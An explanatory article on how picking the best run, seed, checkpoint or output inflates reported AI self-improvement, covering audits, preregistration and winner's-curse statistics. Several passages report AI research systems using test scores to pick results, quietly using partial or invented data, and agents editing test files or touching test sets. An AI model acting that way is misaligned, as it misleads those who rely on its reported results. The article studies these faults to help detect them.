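# How choosing the best run, seed, checkpoint or output inflates reported AI self-improvement

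## Self-improvement loops and the choices researchers make around them

A self-improvement loop is a procedure in which an AI system proposes changes to its own code, instructions or training, tests them, and builds on the ones it keeps. Papers about such loops usually report how many more tasks the system solved after the loop ran than before. That gain depends on both the loop and the researchers' choices around it. They may have run the loop many times under different settings, saved the system at many points along the way, and then reported the best result. Choosing the best result selects for luck as well as real improvement, so the reported gain tends to be larger than what someone else would get by running the same loop once.

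Researchers can inflate reported self-improvement without being dishonest. Picking the best result is common and often sensible, but it misleads readers who take that result as typical.

### One round of a loop

In a hypothetical project, a team uses an agent, a language model that can use tools and work through a task in many steps, to repair bugs in computer programs. The agent follows a page of instructions, which the loop lets it rewrite. In each round, the agent reads the current page and a few tasks it failed, then writes five new versions of the page. A program tries each version on the same 100 bug-repair tasks and counts the repairs that work. The best version replaces the current page only if it scores higher. The loop stops after 30 rounds.

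The 100 tasks whose scores decide which candidate stays are called the selection set. A score on 100 tasks is a rough measurement, since the number solved with the same page might easily be five higher or lower on a different 100 tasks of the same kind. A page can therefore win a round because it is better or because it got lucky, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. So careful teams also set aside a held-out set of tasks, which they use only for the final score and not to make any choices.

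A run is one complete execution of the loop, from the original page to the end of round 30. Two runs of the same loop will rarely end with the same page, because the agent makes random choices as it writes. A program starts its random choices from a number called the seed, so changing the seed gives another run of the same method. When a team uses a model through a company's interface, it often cannot set the seed, and "five seeds" then just means five repeats. The seed can change the results a lot. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms, four copies of one control model, trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 attempts.

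A hyperparameter is a setting the team chooses before a run, such as the number of new versions per round or the number of failed tasks the agent gets to read. A checkpoint is a saved state of the system at one point of a run. Here it is a copy of the current page, but in a loop that trains a model it would be the model's full set of weights.

### Selection by the loop and selection by the researchers

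In 30 rounds, the bug-repair loop tests 150 versions of the page and keeps at most 30. This is selection by the loop, because the rule for accepting or rejecting candidates is part of the described method. Anyone who runs the method benefits from the rule, and the work it requires is included in the reported total, here 15,000 attempted repairs per run. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real loop that proposed 99 rewrites of an agent's code and accepted seven of them by a fixed rule.

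Researchers select outside the described method when they choose which run, seed, setting, stopping point or output to report. The outputs that the loop itself rejects are kept in a log file, so anyone with the log can count them. The runs that researchers reject may survive only in a folder on somebody's disk, and the resources they used usually go unreported too.

Choosing the best of the same five scores can be sound in one part of a study and misleading in another. Suppose the agent solves 50 of the 100 tasks in the selection set with the original page. In round one, it solves 51, 48, 56, 50 and 49 with the five new versions, and the loop keeps the version that scored 56. This is a sound way to decide which page to build on, because anyone else who runs the loop will also get five versions and keep the best, and the team has accounted for all five tests. But the 56 is probably a bit too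 high, since the best of five versions probably had some luck, and it would be a mistake to report it as the agent's true ability.

Now suppose the team runs the whole loop five times, with five seeds, and tests the five final agents on a public benchmark of 100 other tasks. The original agent solves 50 of these tasks, and the final agents solve 51, 48, 56, 50 and 49. The team writes up the run that reached 56 and reports a gain of six tasks. Across the five runs, the average gain was 0.8 of a task, and two runs made the agent worse. Somebody who runs this loop once will get a result somewhere in that range and can't count on the best one. The paper also gives the price of one run, although the team paid for five.

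It makes no difference whether a human or a machine does the picking. If a script uploads the best of five seeds and the paper does not mention it, that is still selection by the researchers. If the team instead writes "run the loop five times and keep the agent with the best score on the selection set" into the method, counts all five runs toward the loop's budget, and scores the winner on held-out tasks, then choosing among seeds is selection by the loop, and a good method. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar system, which reruns its few best settings on fresh seeds and reports the new average in place of the winning score.

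### Two hundred results and one headline

In a larger version of this example, with new scores, the team is unsure how many failed tasks to show the agent in each round, so it tries 2, 4, 8 and 16. It runs each setting with five seeds, which makes 20 runs. In each run it saves a checkpoint after every third round, ten in all, and tests each checkpoint on the 100 benchmark tasks. That gives 20 × 10 = 200 scores that the team could report. The paper reports only one of them, from the run with seed 4 and eight failed tasks per round. At checkpoint 7, saved after round 21, the agent in that run solved 63 tasks, up from 50.

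The count of 200 includes only the results that people chose from. It leaves out the 3,000 versions that the agent wrote and the program tested inside those 20 runs. The loop chose among those by its own rule, so they are part of the method.

Each of the team's decisions looks reasonable on its own, including leaving out settings that work badly and stopping at round 21 because the agent got worse afterward. But the team could identify round 21 as the place to stop only after seeing the scores. The 200 tries are also not independent. The ten checkpoints of a run descend from one another and share much of their text, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. This reduces how much luck is likely to contribute to the best score, but does not eliminate it. The likely contribution can be estimated by calculation.

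The team chose the 63 by comparing the 200 benchmark scores, so the benchmark was the selection set for that choice. The loop itself never saw the benchmark, which counts in the result's favour because the agent cannot have fitted its page to those tasks. But a set of tasks is held out only if both the researchers and the program keep away from it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies and found that 11 reported the best checkpoint on the same benchmark they used for evaluation.

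### What the team can claim with its 63

"Our loop raises the score from 50 to 63" could mean three things. The first is that this output, the page saved at checkpoint 7, makes a strong bug-repair agent. The second is that the loop improved the agent in this one run. The third is that the method reliably improves systems, so anyone who runs the loop can expect a better agent at the end. When the team picks which result to report, it weakens these claims to very different degrees.

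The claim about the output suffers least. Throwing away other pages doesn't change how good the chosen page is, so only the measurement has a problem. The team can easily correct it by settling on the page first, then testing it on a large batch of fresh tasks. If the page solves 58 percent of them, that is a fair estimate regardless of the other 199 results.

An exact check makes even the retest unnecessary. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step, does not become more likely to accept a wrong proof after repeated attempts. As Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a set of open problems for AI systems to settle in Lean, "an accepted proof is a proof". A thousand earlier failures would raise the cost of the proof and matter a great deal to anyone estimating how often the system succeeds, but they would not make the theorem any less true. Choosing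 the best of many scores on 100 bug-repair tasks, however, can inflate the result, because each score is only a sample of what the agent can do.

The claim about the run is harder to establish. Fresh tasks also help here, if the original agent is tested on them too. If the original solves 50 percent of a large fresh batch and the chosen agent solves 58 percent, the agent was better after round 21 than at the start. A team that reports only the checkpoint it chose doesn't show whether the agent was still better after round 30.

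A less obvious problem is that a real gain may not come from the loop's testing. If the scoring program were broken and the loop kept pages at random, some pages would get worse over 20 runs and others would get better. The best one might well beat the original, and a retest would confirm the improvement even though the loop's testing had contributed nothing to it. The agent may happen to write a good page, and the page may then happen to be scored on tasks that suit it. Retesting on fresh tasks removes only the second kind of luck.

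Reporting only the best run weakens the claim about the method most, because that claim is about what runs of this loop usually do. Supporting it takes the results of all 20 runs, and the paper leaves out 19. If most of those 19 ended within a few tasks of 50, the loop does roughly nothing and the team found one exception. If most ended around 60, the loop works well and the headline score of 63 is only slightly inflated. A reader who sees only the 63 cannot tell which is true, and retesting the best run will not help, however many fresh tasks the team uses. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), on detecting faked medical images, provides a real example. The configuration with the study's best single result, 87.0, averaged 79.3 over three seeds, which was statistically no different from a control that learned nothing.

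The choices of seed, setting and checkpoint are not equally harmful. A reader can copy the setting. If showing the agent eight failed tasks works better than showing it two, the reader gets that benefit too, and the team was right to look for it. A reader can also copy the stopping point, although round 21 may have been a high point only in that run. The seed is hardly worth copying, because the same seed produces a different run if the model, the tasks or even a line of code changes.

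### Who did the searching

Many researchers who report self-improvement also claim that the system improved *by itself*. A self-improvement loop searches by proposing candidates, testing them and discarding most of them, so a team that looks over 200 results and keeps one is doing the last part of that search by hand. Machine-learning researchers have long jokingly called this "grad student descent", after gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) seriously describes it as a type of optimization scheme.

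Counting possible outcomes gives a very crude estimate of how much of the search the team supplied. Each round of the loop has six possible outcomes, since either one of the five new pages wins or the old page stays. Three rounds have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible outcomes, so picking one result out of 200 is about as much choosing as the loop does in three of its 30 rounds. But the team's choice affects the headline number more directly, because the team picks by the benchmark score itself. The loop picks pages by their scores on the selection set, which raises the benchmark score only insofar as the pages are really better.

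Finding the largest of 200 numbers takes no insight, so this selection doesn't mean the team taught the agent how to repair bugs. But the selected result still doesn't show what the loop achieves when left alone. If a script did the picking, the autonomous system would consist of 20 runs plus the script, and it would cost 20 times as much as the paper implies. The team may also do more than pick a maximum. Somebody may use their own judgement to abandon a run that looks hopeless after ten rounds, or to restart from a checkpoint that looks promising, and those decisions affect the result.

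The problem grows when a loop is supposed to build on its own output. Suppose the team uses its winning agent as the starting point for another 20 runs, picks a winner again, and repeats this for several generations. The winners' scores may rise steadily, but each increase combines what the agent gained from the loop with what the team gained by choosing. A chart of those scores alone doesn't show how fast the agent would have improved without the team's choices.

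## Finding out how many attempts lie behind a result

The bug-repair team had 200 scores to choose from and reported one, 63. The denominator is the total number of attempts behind a reported result, in this case 200. When a paper doesn't give the denominator, an assessor has to piece it together. The evidence may be in the paper and its appendices, in the code repository (the folder of program files that many teams publish, usually with a dated history of changes), or in the logs the programs wrote while running.

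### An inventory of choices

The search starts with pilots, the small trials done before the first official run to see whether an idea works at all. An abandoned pilot counts as an attempt if the team would have written it up had it worked. It may appear in the paper as a phrase such as "in preliminary experiments", or in the repository as a settings file for an experiment that the paper never mentions. Logs may also have gaps in their numbering, and a run numbered 147 probably had predecessors. If there is no trace of any pilot, the team most likely ran some and didn't keep them. For *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020) interviewed researchers about nine of their published studies and went through the analysis scripts. Some scripts did not retain the full history, so the interviewers probably missed some of the alternatives that the researchers had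 tried.

The number of seeds tried is usually easier to trace. A careful paper reports how many were used and how much the scores varied, and the script that launches the runs often lists them. A single seed of 4 suggests that there were others, whereas many programmers choose 0 out of habit. If the team could not set the seed, the dates of the log files may show how many times it repeated the run. Without information about seeds, a reader can't tell a typical run from the best of many. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering students, notes that a bare claim of a 60% improvement could reflect a real advantage, a single lucky seed or an unrealistic test.

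The values a team tried for each setting matter more than the final values in the appendix. A repository may contain a "sweep" file, which makes a program try several values in turn. An odd final value, such as a learning rate of 0.00037, also suggests that the team tried others, because people rarely start with such a value. If only the final values are available, the number of settings tried is unknown but probably greater than one.

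People often revise prompts, the written instructions for the model, without thinking of it as an experiment. The history of changes to the prompt file may show a dozen versions. A very specific warning, such as an instruction never to edit the test files, probably means that an earlier agent did what it forbids. A long, polished prompt with no saved earlier versions suggests that drafts were lost, and some of them may have been scored.

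To check whether a team chose its stopping point based on the score, an assessor can compare the reported round with the planned number of rounds. The bug-repair team planned 30 rounds but reported round 21, which is reason to look at a plot of the score after every round. If the plot ends at its highest point, or there is no plot, the team may have stopped at round 21 because of the score.

Readers can spot a task subset by comparing the number of tasks in the paper with the number in the official benchmark. Even if the team had a good reason to use a subset, such as cost, it could still have dropped tasks after seeing which ones were solved. A list of task numbers added to the repository before the first run would show that the team chose the subset beforehand.

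Evaluation programs often compute more metrics than the paper reports, such as success on the first try, success within five tries, and cost per repair. The unreported metrics are usually still in the logs. It is a warning sign if the headline metric differs from the one the loop optimized, or if it changes between tables without explanation.

File numbers and captions like "selected examples" suggest that the outputs shown, such as generated programs or papers, came from a larger collection. Without the total, readers can learn little from these outputs about how often the system succeeds.

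The assessor then multiplies the numbers for choices that apply to every run, which is how four settings, five seeds and ten checkpoints made 200, and adds any separate pilots. The total bill gives a rough cross-check, since a team that spent $50,000 on a loop costing $500 per run could have paid for 100 runs. Where a trace is missing, the assessor should enter "unknown" rather than "one".

### How a single analysis can hide many

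Even a team that ran its loop once and discarded nothing can have had many chances to succeed, because it may have chosen how to analyse the data after seeing them. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes this problem using *y* for the data, φ for all the choices in an analysis (which cases to exclude, what to compare, which measure to use) and *T* for the resulting statistical test. Researchers who fix their choices in advance compute *T*(*y*; φ), while those who try many analyses compute *T*(*y*; φ₁), *T*(*y*; φ₂) and so on, and report the best. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers compute a single test but settle its details after seeing the data, so the test is really *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). With different data, they would have made different choices that seemed just as reasonable.

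A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. It covers data the researchers never saw, so it depends on how they would have analyzed those data. Gelman and Loken give the example of two 2013 studies of the menstrual cycle in the same psychology journal. One team compared days 6 to 14 with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both found statistically significant results, and neither had registered its rules beforehand.

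The same thing can happen with a self-improvement loop. Suppose a team runs its loop once and the overall score hardly moves, but the agent gets much better at repairing Python programs. The team reports the Python result and explains, sensibly, that the model has seen a lot of Python. If the gain had been in long programs or in cheaper repairs, the team would have reported and explained that instead. The logs would show no discarded runs, because the team ran the loop only once.

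Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call these open decisions "researcher degrees of freedom" and measured how much they raise the false-positive rate. They simulated experiments with no real effect, where a standard test should give a false positive 5% of the time. Choosing between two outcome measures, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding more participants if the first result wasn't significant raised it to 7.7%. Flexibility about controlling for gender raised it to 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%. A researcher who used all four freedoms would get a false positive 60.7% of the time. In another simulation, researchers began with ten observations per group, tested after each new one, and stopped when the result was significant or they had 50 per group. They got a false positive 22% of the time.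 Picking a checkpoint by watching the score can carry a similar risk.

"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment that appeared to show that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger. The short write-up was truthful, but it omitted a third song, most of the survey questions, and the fact that the researchers had checked the result after about every ten participants. The effect also disappeared unless they controlled for the age of the students' fathers. Statistical corrections for multiple comparisons are hard to apply here, because it is unclear how many of the possible tests to count.

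This can happen without bad intent. Liu and colleagues interviewed authors about why they had tried alternative analyses. In 45% of instances, the reason was opportunism, meaning a search for a desired result. In another 30%, the planned analysis had turned out to be wrong or unworkable. Their reason for leaving results out was to report only desired results in 29% of instances, and to remove analyses they had come to consider incorrect in 31%. The sample was small, so these figures are better evidence of what kinds of reasons exist than of how common each one is.

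### Charting the forks in analyses by AI agents

AI agents make forking paths easier to study, because researchers can have hundreds of agents answer the same question. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) did this and found that agents with different underlying models and personas reached different but defensible conclusions from identical data. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) then introduced a tool that extracts the forks from a collection of analyses. It used 204 of those AI analyses and 19 by human teams, all on whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.

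ForkSCOPE uses language models in three main steps. It first finds the lines in each analysis script that contain a decision and matches those decisions to statements in the written report. Next, it merges differently worded decisions into one option if swapping them would not change what the analysis did. Finally, it groups options into forks. Two options are alternatives at the same fork if one competent analyst could not do both in one script. People review the doubtful cases.

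The 223 analyses contained 3,946 individual decisions, covering 777 options at 317 forks. Most forks were rare. Balaji and colleagues call only 17 pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached the fork and the analysts were really divided over it. The written reports were a poor guide to these decisions. ForkSCOPE recovered, from the prose alone, about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% in the human ones. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report.

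The study also gives a reason to distrust any list of decisions drawn up in advance. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the agents' decisions into a fixed set of categories, and 60% of the most frequent decision points that ForkSCOPE found matched none of those categories.

The counts are approximate. On identical input, the number of forks varied from about 281 to 317, and the share of unstated decisions roughly doubled when a different model did the reading. The common forks were much more stable: all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one build reappeared in a second. A bigger limitation for judging selection is that ForkSCOPE works from the final script and report, so it shows where analysts made different choices but can't recover an analysis that somebody tried and deleted.

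In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) logged all of their AI agents' attempts, including the deleted ones. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. The researchers gave the agents opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, but told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. The results diverged as each side explored different models, and the choice of a final model widened the gap.

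An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reported analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked. We would expect this if each analysis is reasonable and the bias comes from the agent's choice of which one to report. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a person could easily commission dozens and keep the one whose result they liked best.

When the original log is gone, Miao and colleagues suggest approximating the missing set of attempts by having agents generate many plausible analyses of the same data. A published claim's "m-value" is the share of these analyses that would give a claim at least as extreme. In a study of immigration by 42 human teams, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. The method works for data analysis because generating the analyses takes few resources, but re-creating the plausible versions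 of a self-improvement loop could take far more resources than the original project.

### When the system picks its own best result

A program has no career to advance, but automated research systems can still select which results to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run experiments and write papers about them. Like a self-improvement loop, both systems produce several candidate experiments and use an internal scoring step to choose which one to develop further or report.

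In machine learning, researchers normally fit a model on a training set, choose between versions on a validation set, and use a test set once, at the end. In both systems, the scoring step had access to the test results. To find out whether those results influenced its choices, Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects and took five candidates from each, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version with only the test scores inverted, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. Each system chose among the five candidates ten times per project, which gave 200 choices in each condition.

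Inverting the test scores made a large difference, but it would have made none if the scoring step had relied only on training and validation scores.

| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, inverted test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
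| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the lowest-ranked candidate almost half the time when that candidate had the best test score, but never when it had the lowest. Agent Laboratory also chose the lowest-ranked candidate more often when it had the best test score, but still chose the top-ranked candidate most often.

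This shift is partly defensible, because a candidate that does well on validation tasks and badly on test tasks may have a real flaw, and a human researcher might also hesitate to build on it. But once test scores influence the choice, the test set is being used for selection, so the winner's test score is likely to be too high, even though the system now makes the choice instead of a researcher.

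Luo and colleagues looked for three other faults, using a task in which a program must work out a hidden rule about sequences of colored shapes. They invented the task so that the models could not have seen it in training.

In one test, the systems had to pick four benchmarks from 20 datasets of varying difficulty. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, whatever they were. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest group 47.1% of the time when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, and 18.0% when it couldn't.

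Another test was meant to catch systems that looked at the test labels. The researchers made 20% or 30% of those labels wrong, so a system could score well above 80% or 70% only by doing something improper. Neither system looked at the labels. But in two of 20 runs, Agent Laboratory used only part of the data or made up its own, and did not disclose this in the paper. The AI Scientist v2 did something similar in five of 20 runs, four of which reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, and its papers did not always disclose it.

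In the remaining test, the systems could choose between two equally valid metrics, one of which gave a better score. The researchers found no sign that either system deliberately chose the better-scoring one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric came first in the instructions, and The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs, using others instead. An assessor may therefore find an unexplained subset or metric in an automated study even if neither a person nor the system chose it to improve the result.

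### What an audit of the logs can catch

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. A language model judged the projects from the paper alone, and also from the paper, logs and code together.

With the paper alone, the auditor was right 53.5% of the time about whether a project had the fault of reporting the best test result, hardly better than chance. With logs and code as well, it was right 70.0% of the time. The share of faulty projects it flagged rose from 32% to 67%, but the share of sound projects it flagged by mistake did not improve, going from 25% to 27%.

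Those false alarms matter more outside the experiment, where fewer than half of all projects may have the fault. If 20 out of 100 projects have it, an auditor with these rates would flag about 13 of them and about 22 of the 80 without it, so most of the flags would be wrong. A flag is a good reason for a person to read the log, but it isn't enough to reject a paper.

Both systems are from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently. The cases were also partly artificial, because the researchers inverted the test scores by hand and planted some of the faults in the audit, especially data leakage and misuse of metrics. For the selection fault, their instructions provided for giving the auditor the logs of all attempted configurations, which an outside assessor can rarely be sure of having. The published instructions for this fault also end by asking whether the paper involves data leakage,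 which is apparently a copying mistake. If the experiment used that wording, its results may understate what an auditor can do.

Results from a newer system suggest that better records help. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that saves every action in an organized history, and separate audit agents that search it. Their auditor found deliberately inserted errors with an F1 score of 96.5% (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct). People who could question an audit agent reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and code. The audit agents also caught a real fault: in one round, the system had accessed the test set while developing a model. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked that access and repeated the affected work. These results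 are not directly comparable with those of Luo and colleagues, because the errors and records differed.

Complete logs can also contain choices that look sound but result from luck. An AI scientist may choose its next experiment based on a few costly runs, and *ProbeAudit* (2026) warns that the apparently best experiment may win "only because of seed noise". The paper proposes a minimum set of details to report about such choices, but it tested only simple scripted rules, not language-model agents.

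Even a perfect auditor can check only the files it receives. Simmons and colleagues objected to relying on published data for a similar reason, since a journal that lets authors leave a condition out of the report would presumably let them leave it out of the data too. They would rather have authors list everything in the paper and include the word "only", as in "we ran only these five seeds". Authors who left out a sixth seed would then be making a false statement.

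### Fixing the rule before the runs

Preregistration removes much of the need to reconstruct how many attempts were made. Before the runs begin, the team publishes its selection rule and its endpoint, the measurement that will decide whether the loop worked. The bug-repair team could commit to running the loop with ten new seeds, showing the agent eight failed tasks per round and stopping at round 21. It would then test all ten agents and the original on 1,000 unused tasks and report the average difference, counting any crashed run as no gain. The number of attempts behind that result would be ten, however many the team had made before.

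Krishnamachari similarly recommends, for ordinary engineering papers, choosing one primary metric and the test conditions before running anything, then reporting the results for every condition, including those in which the method does not perform best.

One objection to preregistration is that nobody can plan a discovery. Gelman and Loken themselves write that for most of their own projects it "hardly seems possible", because they learned so much by looking at the data. A team developing a new self-improvement loop also doesn't know in advance which settings will work or what will break, and a rule against changing course would make the research worse.

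But only the confirming run needs a plan fixed in advance. The team can explore freely, then fix the method and test it once more on new data. Simmons and colleagues propose the same, and would also accept exploratory work on its own if researchers label it as exploratory and disclose what they did. Gelman and Loken describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large and significant link between political attitudes and visual perception, then repeated the study before publishing, with a large new sample and a fixed plan. The first result implied a better than 99% chance that the repeat would find the effect, but the effect disappeared (p = 0.59).

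This approach suits self-improvement loops better than much of social science, because a team can rerun a loop but researchers can't repeat an event such as a financial crisis. Cost is the main obstacle, since a team that spent its whole budget on one very large training run can't afford ten more and has to present the result as exploratory.

Preregistration can also fail if the team has already tried the plan in private, or registers several plans and publishes the one that worked. Gelman and Loken write that preregistration would be close to meaningless for data the researchers already know well. A team that has scored 200 checkpoints on a public benchmark knows that benchmark well, so the team needs different tasks for its confirming run.

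## Calculating how much gain selection alone can produce

Once an assessor knows how many candidates were tried, they can estimate the gain that picking the best one would produce if the candidates differed only by chance. A reported gain close to that estimate is weak evidence of improvement, while a gain far above it needs another explanation. The calculation requires only the number of candidates, the number of test tasks and a rough success rate.

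### The best of N equally good candidates

Suppose N agents all have the same true success rate, p, and each attempts n tasks. Each agent's score differs from p by chance, typically by about the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). Unless n is small or p is close to 0 or 1, these differences roughly follow a normal distribution.

The best of the N scores falls below a given level only if all N of them do. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one score lies less than x standard errors above p. If the errors are independent, the probability that all N scores do so is Φ(x)^N. The expected lead of the best score over p, in standard errors, is then

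e(N) = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. For N = 2 there is an easier way to get the answer. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average of two errors is zero in the long run, and the distance between them averages 2/√π, about 1.13 standard errors. So the better-scoring of two equally good agents should lead the true rate by about 0.56 standard errors.

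For larger N, the integral has to be computed numerically. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) has a short Python function for the expected gap between the highest and lowest of N values, which is twice e(N). *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists e(N) for every N up to 200. The last two columns of this table apply e(N) to agents that all have a true success rate of 30%.

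| Candidates (N) | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | Expected best score, 50 tasks | Expected best score, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 42.1% | 36.1% |
| 80 | 2.43 | 45.7% | 37.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 46.3% | 38.1% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 47.8% | 38.9% |

If 80 agents all have a true success rate of 30% and each attempts 50 tasks, the standard error of each agent's score is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), about 6.5 points, and the highest score should be about 30 + 2.43 × 6.5 = 46%. A team that reported only this score would seem to have raised the success rate from 30% to 46%, although all 80 agents are equally good. With 200 tasks, the standard error halves to 3.2 points and the highest score should be about 38%.

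Going from 100 candidates to 200 adds only a quarter of a standard error to the gain expected from luck, so an assessor can estimate that gain fairly well without knowing whether a team made 100 attempts or 200. The number of tasks matters much more. The team would need to test each agent on about 3,100 tasks to reduce the gain expected from luck in the best of 80 to 2 points.

In the first section's example, the bug-repair team ran its loop with five seeds and reported the best final agent, which solved 56 of 100 tasks, compared with 50 for the original. With a 50% solve rate on 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points, so the best of five agents that were no better than the original should score about 55.8 by luck, which is almost exactly the team's result.

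√(2 ln N), which some people use as a shortcut for e(N), is an upper bound and is much too high for small N. For four candidates, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). It is still too high for 80 candidates, at 2.96, so an assessor who used it would attribute too much of the gain to luck.

Even a single attempt's result can be inflated if the team reports it only when it beats the baseline. Suppose a change makes an agent 5 points worse, and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. The change will still look like an improvement 16% of the time. Hu and Tang show that when it does, the measured effect is on average about 1.53 standard errors too high. That is 7.6 points here, so the harmful change appears as an average gain of 2.6 points.

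### When some candidates really are better

In practice, agents differ in quality, so the one with the best score also tends to be better than average. Suppose the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of t, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of s. If both follow bell curves and are independent, the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and the winner's expected lead over the average score is e(N) times that.

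Only a fraction of this lead, t²/(s² + t²), comes from real differences in quality. Quality contributes t² to the variance in the scores and luck contributes s², and the lead divides between them in the same proportions. Animal breeders have long used the same formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

With s = 6.5, t = 3 and N = 80, the scores have a standard deviation of about 7.2 points, so the winner should score about 17 points above the average agent. Only 18% of that lead (9/51.25), or about 3 points, should be real. If the average agent solves 30% of tasks, the winner should score about 47% but truly solve about 33%. The winner's tendency to score above its true performance is called the winner's curse.

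The same formula gives a way to correct a score, which statisticians call shrinkage:

estimated true rate = average + t²/(s² + t²) × (winner's score − average).

If the winner scored 48%, for example, the estimate is 30 + 0.18 × 18, or about 33%. The team can work out s from the number of tasks. It can then estimate t by subtracting s² from the variance of all 80 scores. Here t² = 51.25 − 42.25 = 9, so t is 3. But the variance of 80 scores is itself uncertain by about 16%, so the team could easily estimate t as 1 or 4. An assessor who has only the winner's score can't estimate t at all.

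Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on a loop in which a small Qwen language model rewrote its own instructions. With 16 selection tasks, the winners' average measured advantage over the other candidates in their round differed by 5.0 points from their advantage on a large held-out set. After shrinkage, the two were within 0.6 points. Shrinkage works better for an average over runs than for a single run, because a single run's estimate of the real fraction had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. It also does not remove the inflation that builds up when a loop reuses its selection set for many rounds. Measuring that inflation requires unused tasks.

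A larger test reduces the winner's apparent lead but increases its real lead, because the team is more likely to pick a better agent. With 200 tasks instead of 50, s falls to 3.2, and the winner of the 80 agents should appear about 11 points better than average, of which about 5 are real. With perfect measurement, the team would find the best agent, which should be about 7 points better than average.

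Other people can benefit from the real part of the lead if the 80 agents came from 80 settings, but not if they came from 80 seeds of one loop, because anyone who reruns that loop should still expect 30%.

### Shared tasks, nested choices and unusual scores

So far each agent's luck has been independent of the others', but teams usually test all agents on the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every score, so only the luck that differs between agents affects which one wins. If a share ρ of the error variance is common to all agents, the winner's expected luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 80 equally good agents and ρ = 0.5, it falls from 15.7 points to 11.1.

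A value near 0.5 is realistic for some loops. In the runs Hu and Tang analyzed, the candidates shared 40% to 56% of the error variance in their measured gains, because they were compared with the same current version on the same tasks. This shared error can still make every score too high or too low. Testing the original agent on the same tasks cancels much of it, so the difference between two agents' scores is usually more reliable than either score.

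One way to express this is the effective number of attempts, the number of independent attempts that would give the same expected luck. For the 80 agents with ρ = 0.5, it is between 14 and 15. The same agents would have a different effective number for the probability that at least one of them passes a significance test.

The bug-repair team's 200 scores are harder to analyze because they come from ten checkpoints in each of 20 runs. If all 200 were independent and no page were better than the original, the best should score 50 + 2.75 × 5 = 63.7, slightly more than the headline score of 63. If the ten checkpoints in each run were effectively the same page, there would be only 20 attempts, and the best should score 59.3. If half of the error variance were also common to all the runs, these figures would fall to 59.7 and 56.6. Luck could therefore explain between half and all of the 13-point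 gain. An assessor would need the task-by-task results behind the 200 scores to narrow this range.

The effective number of candidates is also smaller when some are obviously worse than the rest. If 60 of the 80 agents crash on almost every task, only 20 can win, and the winner's expected luck is 12 points instead of 16. Counting all 80 therefore overestimates the luck, while the formula for differing candidates underestimates it, because the crashes increase t without giving the winner any real advantage.

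Hu and Tang found a milder version of this problem in their loops, where an occasional rewrite was disastrous. Their predictions of the real fraction were off by 0.064 on average when they used a bell curve, and by 0.034 when they used the actual distribution of effects.

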